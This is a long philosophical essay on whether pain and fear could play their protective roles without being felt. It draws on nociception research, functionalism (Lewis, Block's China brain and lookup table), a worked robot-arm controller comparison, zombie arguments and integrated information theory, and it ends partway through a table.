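# Whether functional equivalence can hold without consciousness for states like pain and fear

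## What would it mean to have pain's function without its feeling?

Pain and fear protect animals by stopping them from damaging themselves, teaching them what to avoid and changing what they want. People also feel these states, usually as something bad. Touching a hot stove involves most of these elements. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a creature or machine that felt nothing could have all the same protective functions.

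The hand comes away first. Nerve endings in the skin called nociceptors, which respond to stimuli that damage tissue or soon will, send a signal to the spinal cord. There the reflex pathway acts on the signal before it has reached the brain, according to StatPearls, a medical reference work. The hurt arrives a little later, and it can come in two waves. Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010), in *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, heated volunteers' skin with a laser, had them stop the beam when they felt pain, and worked out that the signals travelled along two sets of fibres, at about 13 and 0.8 metres per second. Over a metre of nerve the fast fibres need less than a tenth of a second and the slow ones more than a second. (Not every withdrawal is a reflex. Someone whose arm warms slowly in the sun may notice the pain, think about it and then move.)

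Slower effects follow the reflex. The person holds the hand still and keeps things away from it, which helps it heal, according to *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens*. The person may also grimace, moan or ask for help. *The relationship between guarding, pain, and emotion* (Olugbade, Bianchi-Berthouze and Williams, 2019) describes a way to sort pain behaviour into communicative acts like these and protective ones. The person also learns from the pain. In early experiments recounted in *How Accurate Appraisal of Behavioral Costs and Benefits Guides Adaptive Pain Coping*, dogs that received electric shocks learned to jump a barrier to safety, and jumped sooner with each new exposure. An unfeeling substitute for pain that produced only the reflex would therefore lack most of pain's function.

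### The parts of pain and of fear

Nociception is the detection and processing of actual or threatened tissue damage, whether or not anyone feels anything. *Nociception versus Pain*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a patient under general anaesthesia whose heart rate and blood pressure rise during surgery, which is nociception without pain. Pain can also occur without nociception, as it does in some people after a stroke. Nociception can also start before damage occurs. Heat nociceptors start firing at around 38 to 42°C, while tissue proteins start to break down at about 45°C, so Morrison, Perini and Dunham (2013), in *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*, treat the signal as an estimate of risk.

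Felt pain has a sensory side, which includes where it is, how strong it is, and whether it burns or stabs. It also has an unpleasant, or affective, side, which goes with wanting the pain to stop. The philosopher Adam Shriver describes two brain pathways that serve these sides, and uses them to explain why some patients report pain that does not bother them. Some of these patients have taken morphine or had brain surgery for cancer pain, and a very few have pain asymbolia, a condition that usually follows brain damage.

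The two-pathway picture may be too simple. *Animal Pain* (Allen, 2004) draws on a review by Coghill, who found that the early studies of surgical patients had assessed their pain only minimally. More careful studies found that after prefrontal surgery people complained less but tolerated acute painful stimuli worse than before. No one has found a single brain region whose destruction abolishes the experience of pain. Location and unpleasantness are still different features of an experience, even if the brain does not handle them in separate places, and that difference is enough for the question here.

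Suffering is different from pain. A runner can have a sore calf without suffering, and a widower can suffer terribly with nothing wrong in his body. R. M. Hare distinguished the two in a 1972 paper, which Shriver cites as one of the earliest in ethics to discuss people who feel pain without minding it.

Fear can likewise be separated into defensive responses (freezing, fleeing, flinching), bodily arousal (a racing heart, sweating) and the feeling of being afraid. Morrison and colleagues describe a defensive response that needs no injury. If an experimenter stimulates a nerve in a person's arm while the hand moves quickly towards the face, the person blinks, most strongly when the hand is nearest the face. Nobody would conclude from a blink that the person was frightened. The dogs at the barrier are a harder case. The review that recounts the experiment uses the phrase "fear-like behavior",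 which leaves open whether they felt afraid.

### Feeling and role

A creature has phenomenal consciousness, or feeling, when there is something it is like for it to be in its current state. A person with a burnt hand has feeling in this sense, and a smoke alarm presumably doesn't. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. A creature could have feeling without much valence, as when a person looks at a grey wall. So a replacement for pain might lose the unpleasantness and still feel like something, which is a smaller change than losing feeling altogether.

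The functional role of a state is what typically causes it and what it causes in behaviour and in other states. Pain is typically caused by damage or threatened damage. Its effects include withdrawal, guarding, a shift of attention, a desire for the pain to stop, a memory that changes later choices and, in humans, a report. The word "typically" allows for exceptions, such as a headache not caused by injury.

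1000-Word Philosophy's *Philosophy of Pain* (2025) contrasts the view that the pain system provides information about damage with the view that it prompts actions that keep its owner safe as circumstances change. Morrison and colleagues take the second view and treat pain as "an action problem". The choice affects what would count as a substitute for pain. A dashboard warning light gives information about damage, but it may not prompt action because a driver can ignore it.

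### Why "unfelt pain" is the wrong name for the question

In standard medical usage, an unfelt pain is a contradiction. Since 1979, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience", and the World Health Organization and many other bodies have adopted its definition. Under the current wording, the experience must be associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resemble one that is. In a note to the 1979 definition, the association wrote that activity in nociceptors and their pathways is not pain, because pain is always a psychological state.

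*The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains how a task force arrived at the current wording and lists the rival definitions it considered. One of these, which Wright proposed in 2011, defines pain as an unpleasant sensation that evolved to motivate behaviour that limits damage or promotes recovery. This definition includes pain's function but, like all the others on the list, keeps the sensation. The philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea wrote to the task force to object that the 1979 definition confused what it is to be in pain with how anyone can tell. They proposed defining pain as a conscious experience and listing its signs separately.

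People don't usually speak of pain that isn't felt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* entry gives the example of a man with a damaged thigh and a completely effective anaesthetic. Few people would say that he is in pain but cannot feel it, and the entry describes any talk of unfelt pains as having "an air of paradox".

This leaves open whether something else could do what pain does, but it would need another name. An "insentient substitute" is a state or device that takes over the role of pain or fear without feeling like anything. The definition also gives little help with doubtful cases. Devor, in a text that accompanies the IASP's terms, recommends saying "nociception" where nobody can tell whether there is a conscious percept, as with animals or people who cannot report. That usage is careful, but people caring for such patients still have to judge whether they feel pain.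 Pistoia, Sacco and colleagues (2016), in *Disorders of Consciousness*, cite a European survey in which 56% of doctors thought that patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness, could feel pain.

### Pearce's claim

The philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s for using biotechnology to abolish suffering. In *Should we eliminate the human ability to feel pain?*, Dvorsky (2012) asked him whether this was feasible, and Pearce replied that "the function of nociception and the experience of phenomenal pain are distinct". He concluded that the task was to copy pain's signalling role without its "raw feels".

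If he is right, medicine could in principle end the suffering without exposing people to the injuries that pain now prevents. Behaviour would also be weaker evidence that an animal or machine feels pain, which matters for how to treat those that act as if they do.

Pearce gives two reasons to think pain's function does not require its feeling. The first is that robots can respond adaptively to harmful stimuli without any discomfort. The second is that people with congenital analgesia never feel pain. They do badly, and Pearce thinks they would not survive on the savannah, but he attributes this to losing the signal and proposes restoring that signal by other means.

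The robot argument doesn't prove as much as he needs. It assumes that the robots feel nothing, which most people would grant for the robots of 2012. It also draws a conclusion about pain from evidence about nociception. Both sides accept that a system can detect damage and react to it without feeling, as the anaesthetised patient does. But pain has a larger role, which includes guarding the injury, changing desires and learning. A robot arm that pulls back from heat performs only a small part of that role.

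Congenital analgesia is weaker evidence than either side tends to suppose. Plaghki and colleagues say that people with the condition live very short lives when nobody protects them, and take this as a clear illustration of pain's value for survival. Allen objects that several other parts of the nociceptive system also fail in these people, so nobody can attribute the harm to the missing experience. Pearce's account of the genetics supports Allen's point. Some of the mutations that abolish pain disable the gene SCN9A, which codes for sodium channels at the endings of the nociceptors, so the signal fails near its source and everything that depends on it fails too. Because these people lack both pain's function and its feeling, they cannot show what would happen to someone who lacked only the feeling.

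Pearce also conflates two possible replacements for pain. One would use dips in well-being as warnings, which removes the unpleasantness but keeps the experience. The other would use smart prostheses, and only a device of this kind could be an insentient substitute.

### Three answers

One answer is that a state could have pain's function without its feeling, because the two are separate. Pearce holds this view, as do philosophers who think a zombie, an imagined physical duplicate of a person with no experience, is a coherent idea. Allen provides some evidence for it, although he suspects that conscious pain has functions of its own. He describes experiments on rats in which the severed spinal cord still supported learning from shocks to the hind legs, even though no signals reached the brain.

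Other philosophers think an unfeeling equivalent is impossible because anything that fills pain's functional role feels pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version on which the role constitutes pain's unpleasantness, so an engineer who copied the whole role would have built something that feels pain. The encyclopedia raises a difficulty for a related theory, on which the painfulness of a pain consists in the sufferer's desire for it to stop. Intuitively, people want pain to stop because it hurts, and the theory seems to reverse this explanation. Anyone who identifies the feeling with the role needs to answer the same objection.

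Another reason for saying no is that a substitute would fall short, because feeling has a function that nothing else performs. Allen suggests that people judge, often afterwards, whether a given level of pain was worth the reward, and that this judgment changes what they do next. Since the intensity of pain tracks damage only loosely, a creature might benefit from comparing its pains by how they feel. He presents this only as a possibility.

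The two reasons for saying no lead to different expectations. If feeling contributes something that no insentient mechanism can, an insentient copy will fail at something, and experimenters could in principle find out what. If the role brings feeling with it, a complete copy will never fail and will behave exactly as Pearce would predict. Experiments on spinal cords, patients and robots can therefore provide evidence about whether feeling makes such a contribution, but they can do very little to settle the dispute between Pearce and someone who thinks a complete copy would feel pain.

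### What "possible" means

A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is possible under the actual laws of nature if those laws allow it, and it is buildable if people could make it with materials and knowledge they have or might get. Anything people can build is possible under the laws of nature, and anything possible under those laws is logically possible, but the reverse doesn't hold in either case. For example, a pig the size of a planet is logically possible, but the laws of nature don't allow it.

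Philosophers often recognise another kind of impossibility, which matters for the view that identifies feeling with role. They say that water could not have been anything other than H₂O, although logic alone could not have revealed this. Similarly, someone might hold that pain's role could not exist without feeling, while admitting that it is not contradictory to describe a state that has the role but no feeling.

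Pearce's claim is about what people can build, and he expected the experience of pain to become optional later this century. A person can therefore accept zombies as logically possible and still reject his programme. The laws of nature might tie experience to certain kinds of brain activity, so that any nervous system able to perform all of pain's functions would also feel. A working substitute would show that pain's function without its feeling is possible in every sense, provided that somebody could establish that the substitute felt nothing.

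## When do two states count as functionally equivalent?

Two things can have the same function at one level of detail and different functions at another. A smoke alarm and a dog can both wake a household when the kitchen catches fire, so they match if only waking people matters. The dog also runs for the door, and may refuse to enter the kitchen the next day. Anyone who claims that an unfeeling state could be functionally equivalent to pain therefore has to say how much of pain's function it would match.

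### Pain's jobs

Pain and the nociception that usually comes with it together serve at least six functions: withdrawal, guarding, learning, report, calling for help, and weighing damage against other goals, as when a cook holds on to a hot dish long enough to reach the table.

These jobs need different things from a mechanism. Withdrawal needs only a current signal, but guarding needs a state that outlasts the heat. Learning needs a lasting change in how the creature responds, and weighing needs a scale on which avoiding a burn can be compared with getting a meal. Report needs a link from the state to speech. Bartlett's *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience* gives the example of a patient who attends to a pain because a doctor has asked how severe it is.

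People usually assume that a single state, pain, performs most of these six functions. An engineer could instead build six devices, one for each function. Whether the six devices together would be functionally equivalent to pain depends on whether equivalence concerns only the results or also the internal processes that produce them.

### Defining pain by its role

Functionalists want to define pain by its causes and effects. Some of those effects are mental, such as the desire to be rid of the pain, and it is hard to describe that desire without mentioning pain again. The philosopher David Lewis avoided the circle by adapting a method of Frank Ramsey's. It starts from a theory of pain, which can be very short:

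*Damage causes pain. Pain causes withdrawal and a desire to be rid of the pain. That desire causes a search for relief.*

The next step is to replace the mental words with letters, x for the pain and y for the desire, and to keep the words for physical causes and for behaviour:

*Damage causes x. x causes withdrawal and y. y causes a search for something that will end x.*

The definition then says that there are states that fit this pattern, and that to be in pain is to be in the one marked x. If T(x, y) stands for the lettered theory:

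*P is in pain if and only if ∃x ∃y [T(x, y) and P is in x].*

Neither "pain" nor "desire" appears on the right-hand side, so the definition is not circular. Each letter gets its meaning from its place in the pattern. Strictly, "search" should also be replaced by a description of movements, because functionalists want the outputs in physical terms. A serious version would have many more letters, for states such as fear, belief and memory, and more lines, to cover guarding and report.

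Such a definition is only as good as its theory. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) uses a toy theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and an "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. Block points out that someone could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states that fit this pattern, and that the machine would not be in pain. Functionalists can accept this. They believe that being in pain is the same thing as fitting the pattern of some richer theory, but they disagree about where to find that theory. Lewis and others take it from common sense, while Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor expected it to come from scientific psychology. A scientific theory can include details that no ordinary person knows, so fewer things will fit it.

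### The madman and the Martian

The pattern of causes and effects is the role, and the physical state that fills it in a given creature is the occupant. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis imagined a madman who has the brain state that other people have when they are in pain. In him it doesn't play the role of pain, because it makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who reacts to injury as people do and tries to stop whatever is hurting him. The Martian's pain plays the same role as human pain, but he has a hydraulic mind, and the occupant is the inflation of cavities in his feet. Lewis thought that both were in pain.

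His solution was to define pain relative to a population. Roughly, a creature is in pain when it is in the state that usually fills the role in creatures of its kind. The madman qualifies because his brain state fills the role in most people. But this seems to have an odd consequence. If everybody died except the madman and a few others like him, his state would no longer fill the role in most of the population, and he would stop being in pain although nothing in his body had changed.

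An insentient substitute would, like the Martian's cavities, be a different occupant of the same role. The idea that different physical states can fill one mental role is called multiple realizability, and pain is a common example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry. Lewis's verdict on the Martian leaves little room for an occupant that feels nothing. In his postscript to the paper, he answers the objection that functionalists forget how pain feels by saying that the objector is "just talking about pain and various aspects of its functional role". That reply will persuade people who already accept his definition, but someone who can imagine a Martian with inflated feet and no feeling will want an argument.

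The madman is relevant to a different claim, that a state cannot be pain without playing the role. Bartlett argues against this claim with a case from Michael Antony. Sam's pain has just begun, and a signal is travelling from the active part of his brain to the part that plans actions. Before it arrives, someone disables the planning part. Sam's state can no longer lead him to plan a search for aspirin, so a functionalist who counts such planning as essential to pain must say that the pain has stopped. Bartlett finds this implausible, because a change in a pain that Sam was attending to would change what he thinks or does at that moment, and disabling an idle region could not do that.

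Functionalists can answer that the role belongs to more than the active region. Sydney Shoemaker called the active state the "core realizer", and he used "total realizer" for the core plus everything that is ready to respond to it. An engineer could therefore replace only the core of pain with a small device, leaving the rest of the brain to produce the desire for relief, the planning and the complaints, or replace the total realizer with a machine. With the small device, the rest of the person's brain would still react to it and might produce feeling of its own.

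### Four standards

People who disagree about substitutes for pain often have different standards of equivalence in mind. One standard is behavioural equivalence, which holds when two systems would give the same outputs for the same inputs, including inputs they never receive.

A match in everyday role requires inner states that cause one another in the way common sense describes. It is stricter than a behavioural match about inner states, but it allows differences in behaviour. Two people with toothache both have a state with pain's everyday role, even if one swears and the other goes quiet.

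Two systems match in algorithm if they go through the same steps to get from input to output. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and behave just as humans do. Psychologists then discover that the two species process information differently, as two computer programs might if one drew inferences directly from English sentences and the other first translated them into logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent.

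The most demanding standard is a match in causal organisation down to single neurons. Every neuron must have a counterpart, and the counterparts must respond to one another as the neurons do. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, says that most philosophers now explain the mind by organisation at about this level, including the wiring deep inside the brain. He disagrees and thinks that only the inputs and outputs matter.

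### A machine that matches behaviour and nothing inside

Block's 1981 paper also describes a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Programmers list every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, and the machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. It does the same at each later turn, matching the whole exchange so far. Its replies would make sense whatever anyone typed, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

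He extends the idea from conversation to all behaviour. If the senses can register only a finite number of differences, only a finite number of sequences of stimulation are possible in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a movement for each. In Pelczar's version, a computer replaces the brain and communicates with the body's nerves by radio. The computer uses a set of numbered spreadsheets. Each row pairs a state of the senses with a command to the muscles and gives the number of the sheet to open next. The sheet has to change because with a single sheet the same input would always produce the same output, and the body could never learn.

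After a burn, a body with this controller would flinch, limp for two weeks, avoid the stove and shout for a doctor, but the only process between the burn and the shout would be a search through a table. Block was writing about intelligence, and he notes that philosophers had already rejected the behavioural standard for pain, because a perfect actor could show every sign of pain and have none. The table is a more extreme case, because the actor has a mind and a reason to pretend.

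Ben-Yami and Pelczar dispute Block's conclusion. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Pelczar is willing to credit the spreadsheet body with a mind. He argues that natural selection favoured brains mainly for the behaviour they produced, so the capacities it favoured, including intelligence, are capacities for turning inputs into outputs. He admits that a critic could still say that thinking consists partly in how the brain does its job. He also says that the spreadsheet brain would need more resources than the physical universe contains. The table is therefore at most a logical possibility, but that is enough to show that matching behaviour does not logically guarantee matching inner processes.

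### Three controllers for one arm

Suppose a robot arm fetches parts across a bench with a hot plate in the middle, and an engineer can choose between three controllers for it.

The fixed reflex has one rule, which is to pull back when the sensor at the tip reads more than 45°C.

The learned-penalty controller has a number, h, that rises with heat. When h is high, the arm pulls back, a routine tries out movements until h falls, and the path that the arm was on loses 5 points. Before each reach, the controller adds up the points for every path and takes the best. If a part is worth 4 points and the detour around the plate costs 2, then after one burn the direct path scores 4 − 5 = −1 and the detour scores 4 − 2 = 2, so the arm goes round. If someone blocks the detour, the arm stays where it is, because doing nothing scores 0. If the detour is blocked but the part is worth 8 points, the direct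 path scores 3 and the arm crosses the heat. (Once it has decided to cross, it ignores the rule about pulling back.)

The builders of the lookup table listed every sequence of inputs that could occur in an hour, then worked out and recorded the movement the learned-penalty controller would make after each. The table contains neither h nor points.

| Test | Fixed reflex | Learned penalty | Lookup table |
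|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls back at the first touch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the plate next time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Crosses the heat for a valuable part | No | Yes | Yes |
| Still avoids the plate after an hour | No | Yes | No |
| Has inner states that fit the x-and-y definition | No | Yes | No |
| Uses the learned-penalty algorithm | No | Yes | No |
| Matches an animal neuron by neuron | No | No | No |

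Three controllers can respond identically to a first harmful touch even if one uses a fixed reflex, one learns a penalty from the contact, and one looks up its responses in a table covering an hour of inputs. The second reach distinguishes the reflex from the other two because it does not change with experience. External tests cannot distinguish the learned penalty from the table until the hour ends and the table has no more entries.

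An engineer who opened the box would find the difference sooner. Setting the stored penalty to zero makes the learned-penalty controller reach for the hot plate again. The table has no such setting, so the engineer would have to rewrite a vast number of rows to produce the same change. Grouping all the rows that follow a burn under the name h would only label what the table is going to do, without creating a value that anyone could adjust.

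The learned-penalty controller satisfies the definition with x and y, if heat counts as damage. Heat raises h, and a high h causes withdrawal and starts a search for a way to lower it. Hardly anyone would say that the arm is in pain. A functionalist will reply that the definition leaves out too much, since the arm does not guard a damaged joint, report anything or call for help. The engineer could add these behaviors one by one, and at some point the functionalist would have to say that the arm is in pain or explain what is still missing.

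### Too coarse or too fine

Block thinks that functionalists cannot avoid this difficulty. If they define mental states loosely, they attribute minds to things that have none, such as a body controlled by little men pressing buttons inside its head, or by the population of China. He calls this fault liberalism. If they define mental states tightly enough to exclude such things, they also exclude creatures that have minds but work differently from humans, a fault he calls chauvinism.

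People who claim that pain could have an unfeeling substitute have a similar problem. Examples of a coarse match are easy to find, such as the learned-penalty controller, but a critic can say that they leave out whatever feeling does. A match down to the neuron leaves out much less, but it may also copy whatever produces feeling in the brain, so the critic can say that the substitute hurts. (Thought experiments in which chips replace neurons one at a time rely on this.) The substitute therefore has to match pain closely enough to do everything pain does, but coarsely enough to leave out the feeling. Assuming it feels nothing, the lookup table would qualify until its entries ran out, but nobody could build it. It is still an open question whether any substitute that can be built would qualify.

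The problem is less serious for Pearce than for a philosopher who thinks feeling contributes nothing. Pearce needs something that keeps people from injuring themselves, so it would be enough to reproduce the protective behaviour that pain causes in situations people actually meet. The philosopher's claim covers everything pain causes, including people's thoughts about how much it hurts.

### Could other materials do the same things?

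The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, doubts that anything other than living tissue can match a brain's functions in fine detail. He thinks a machine of metal and silicon would not do everything a brain does. He therefore sees a mistake in the question functionalists usually ask, which is whether a machine that did everything a brain does could lack a mind because of its material. In an animal, processing information is tied to staying alive. Cells maintain themselves and control their boundaries while they signal to one another, and responding changes how they respond later. Engineers design computers not to change in this way unless a program makes them.

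The 2023 talk *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* uses timing as its simplest example. If a process takes a millisecond longer in a copy of a brain than in the brain itself, the copy is slightly different. It makes no sense to ask how exact the timing must be for a "perfect" duplicate, because there are only degrees of similarity.

Godfrey-Smith credits Rosa Cao with prompting him to think this way. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, and that the brain's parts do a great deal besides firing. Pober and Schwitzgebel summarize the case in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*. Nitric oxide passes freely through cell membranes and acts on structures inside. Blood flow and supporting glial cells also affect neurons. A chip that replaced a neuron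 would have to respond to all of this and change its future responses accordingly, and they conclude that probably only another biological neuron could. Simulation may not avoid the problem. Cao points to the massive amount of computation needed to simulate a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond.

If these arguments are right, the laws of nature probably rule out a silicon copy of the pain system that matches it in every relevant detail. Neither side could then use such a copy as a test case, because none could exist, with or without pain. But the arguments don't rule out a coarse substitute. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a robot can really perceive and learn, in a coarse sense, but sees no reason to think it would have experience like ours. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, by Schwitzgebel, describes a related view on which a computer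 could have the broad capacities of a conscious dog or frog and still lack the low-level processes that consciousness requires. Such a machine would be an insentient substitute, so some of the strongest doubters of machine consciousness are committed to something close to Pearce's claim.

Functionalists usually reply that not every detail matters. David Chalmers, as Godfrey-Smith reports, argues that because a neural process does not give exactly the same result every time, a copy need only give results within the range that the original might have produced. Godfrey-Smith answers that the small differences accumulate, because neurons continually change through their own activity. They do accumulate, but a person's own brain also changes over the years, and toothache still hurts in old age. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, makes a similar point about organisms, which keep their functions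 steady while their material constantly changes. Brunet raises a different objection to Godfrey-Smith, arguing that some existing machines already meet his fine-grained conditions for sentience.

Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that an exact match probably needs neurons, but deny that consciousness in general does. They compare this to making a corkscrew, which can be done with many materials, though very few will produce a moulded plastic one of a particular shape. Similarly, the exact throb of a human toothache might need human tissue, though some other kind of pain might not. If a machine doesn't closely match the human pain system, its builders therefore can't infer that it feels nothing, because it could still feel a different kind of pain.

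Cao's doubts apply mainly to the brain's states and processes as a whole. She is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer details matter there. Pulling a limb away from heat is such a capacity, unlike weighing an injury against everything else a person cares about. Which details matter also depends on which of pain's functions is being copied. An extra millisecond of delay makes no difference to whether someone keeps weight off a broken ankle for six weeks, but Godfrey-Smith thinks it would make a tiny difference to the experience.

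## Why think the role could be filled without feeling?

In 1972 Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected that a system might fit the functionalist definition of pain yet feel nothing. This is called the absent qualia objection, because philosophers use "qualia" for the way experiences feel, such as the hurt of a burn. If such a system were possible, the definition would be wrong, and an unfeeling substitute for pain would be possible in at least one sense.

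### A mind run by the population of China

Block developed the objection in 1978, starting from a simple kind of functionalism that describes minds with machine tables. A machine table lists a system's output and next state for each combination of current state and input. His example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. If it gets a five-cent coin in its first state, it dispenses nothing and goes into its second state. If it then gets another five cents, it dispenses a Coke and returns to its first state. According to this kind of functionalism, a person also has a table, with far more states, and pain is one of them.

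Block imagined the people of China running one person's table for an hour. He chose China because it had about a billion inhabitants. Each citizen gets a two-way radio and one small task. Satellites display a letter, visible to everyone, that stands for the current state. One citizen's job might be to wait until the letter is G and a certain signal arrives, then send a certain reply and change the letter to M. The signals come by radio from the nerves of an artificial human body, and the replies control its movements.

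If this body put its hand on a stove, it would snatch the hand away, scream, and be wary of the stove for the rest of the hour. The citizens would only be watching for letters and working their radios. None of them would have a burnt hand, and it is hard to believe that the population of China as a whole would be in pain. But the system would be in the table state that is supposed to be pain. So either the population as a whole would be in pain, or pain is not a state in the table.

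Block claims only that it is doubtful whether the system feels anything. Anyone who shares that doubt must doubt, to the same extent, that pain is a state in the table. He also argues that it doesn't matter that the system runs for only an hour, because a table describes what a system would do with any input, including inputs it never gets. The system would be very slow, but he replies that intelligent aliens might also be so slow that people could understand them only by watching speeded-up films of them.

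Hilary Putnam had already tried to exclude cases like this one by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can be made of parts that could feel pain themselves, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single sufferer. Block replies with a story about tiny aliens who fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and other particles. A traveller who ate food made of these ships would, after a few years, consist mostly of them. Her nerves would work as before, and Block sees no reason to think she would stop feeling pain. Having minds among its parts therefore doesn't prevent a system from feeling. His worry about the China case is that neither human psychology nor human neuroscience need be true of the system.

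This explanation narrows the objection. The China case counts most against functionalists who take pain's role from common sense, and Block himself thinks it counts less against those who take it from scientific psychology. A system that matched people's psychology in detail would differ from them less, so the intuition that it felt nothing would be weaker.

Intuitions about what can feel are also unreliable. Block admits that a brain doesn't look any more capable of feeling than a crowd of people does. People know that brains can produce feeling because they have brains and they feel, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a billion people with radios. The body's screams aren't good evidence of pain, since the best explanation for them is that somebody designed the system to imitate a person. That doesn't rule out pain, though, and a functionalist with other grounds for the theory can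 accept the strange conclusion that the system feels it.

Many people think the role could be filled without feeling, according to Block's *Qualia* (1995). William Lycan tried to exclude strange cases such as the citizens' network by requiring that a state's role include its evolutionary purpose and some details of human physiology, which the network lacks. Block in effect repeats his charge of chauvinism, and adds that functionalism was supposed to ignore what a system is made of.

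### The zombie argument

The population of China is physically nothing like a brain, whereas a zombie would match a conscious person in every physical detail. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, describe a zombie that puts its hand on a hot stove by mistake, yells and pulls back just as anyone would, but feels no pain. David Chalmers made the best-known case for such creatures in 1996. Applied to pain, the argument goes like this:

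1. People can conceive, without contradiction, of a physical duplicate of someone with a burnt hand who feels no pain.
2. Anything that people can conceive of in this way is possible.
3. So there could be a creature that had everything physical in common with the burnt person and felt no pain.
4. If pain were nothing more than something physical, any such creature would feel it.
5. So pain is something more than anything physical.

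The argument also applies to functional roles. A zombie's states have the same physical causes and the same effects on its movements as the person's states, down to single neurons, so if zombies are possible, no physically specified role guarantees feeling. The second step doesn't claim that zombies are possible under the actual laws of nature, so a defender of the argument can agree that every physical duplicate of the burnt person in this universe would feel pain.

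Critics dispute the first two steps. Daniel Dennett denies that zombies are possible, and thinks people who claim to imagine one haven't imagined it in enough detail. Others accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that being able to conceive of something shows that it is possible.

The case for an insentient substitute for pain doesn't depend on whether zombies are possible. The substitute only has to do what pain does, at some stated level of detail, and it need not physically resemble a nervous system. Someone who believes that feeling depends entirely on physical make-up has to reject zombies, because a zombie has the same make-up as a person who feels. They can still consistently say that a silicon device with pain's role feels nothing, because its make-up is different.

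Block draws this distinction for a related puzzle, in which two people use colour words in the same way but red things look to one the way green things look to the other. He thinks any materialist should deny that this could happen to two physically identical people, but should allow that it could happen to two people who were only functionally identical. The same reasoning applies to missing feelings. So refuting the zombie argument would not refute Pearce, because his smart prostheses would not be physical copies of anything in the body.

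### Kripke on pain and Levine's reply

The second step of the zombie argument needs support, because people can apparently conceive of impossible things. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine finding out that water isn't H₂O, though many philosophers think it couldn't be anything else. Levine's *On Leaving Out What It's Like* sets out Saul Kripke's explanation of such cases and compares water with pain, using the firing of C-fibres (slow fibres that carry pain signals) as a stand-in for whatever physical process pain might be.

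A person who thinks she is imagining water that isn't H₂O is really imagining another liquid that looks and tastes like water. That liquid is possible, but she is wrong to call it water. Kripke argued that the same explanation fails for someone who imagines pain without C-fibre firing. That person would have to be imagining something that feels like pain but isn't pain, which is impossible because any state that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain without C-fibre firing is possible, and therefore that pain isn't C-fibre firing.

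Functionalists can accept that conclusion, since they think many different physical states could play pain's role. But Kripke's point about pain applies to them too. If a state is pain exactly when it feels like pain, then a state that played pain's whole role without any feeling would be an insentient substitute for pain, not a pain that its owner had failed to notice.

Levine accepts that people can imagine pain without C-fibres, and even that nobody can explain this away as they can when people imagine water without H2O. But he denies that it shows anything about what pain is. What people can imagine depends on what they know and how they think, and he sees no guarantee that even their clearest ideas will match the world. Pain might therefore be the firing of C-fibres, or the filling of a functional role, even though people can imagine one without the other.

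Levine thinks the thought experiments reveal an explanatory gap. Once someone knows enough chemistry, they can no longer conceive of H₂O failing to boil and freeze as water does, because the chemistry explains why it must. But even to someone who knew everything about C-fibres, it would still seem conceivable that they could fire without any pain. Levine says this is because none of that knowledge explains why their firing hurts. Learning what role the firing plays doesn't explain it either.

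Levine also has a reason to think that feelings are physical. If they weren't, it would be hard to understand how a pain could make someone shout or believe that she was hurt. Frank Jackson, who argued against physicalism in the 1980s, accepted that feelings have no physical effects, a view called epiphenomenalism.

If Levine is right, the zombie argument fails at its second step, but whether pain's role brings feeling with it remains an open question. The gap makes that question hard to answer in practice for a new device, because as long as nobody can explain why pain's role should feel like anything, nobody can work out from the role alone whether an artificial replacement would hurt.

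### A theory on which function and feeling come apart

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) is a claim about the actual world and doesn't rely on what people can imagine. Tononi starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being unified and specific, and infers what a physical system would need in order to have them. He concludes that the system's parts must affect one another in such a way that the whole constrains its own past and future more than the separate parts do.

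The theory measures this with a number, φₛ. Roughly, a researcher calculates how strongly the system's present state determines its own previous and next states, then repeats the calculation with some of the connections cut. φₛ is based on the cut that weakens this link the least for its size. If that cut makes no difference, φₛ is zero and the system is not a single conscious thing. A second number, Φ, measures how rich the system's causal structure is, and according to the theory this structure is the experience.

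*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis et al., 2022) describes three electronic circuits, each controlling a tollbooth that opens after eight coins. Each circuit has three units that can be on or off, which allows eight combinations, and each coin moves the circuit to the next combination. The circuits differ in how their units are connected. The calculations are for the moment after the first coin, when the first unit is on and the other two are off.

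| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 | Circuit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens after eight coins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
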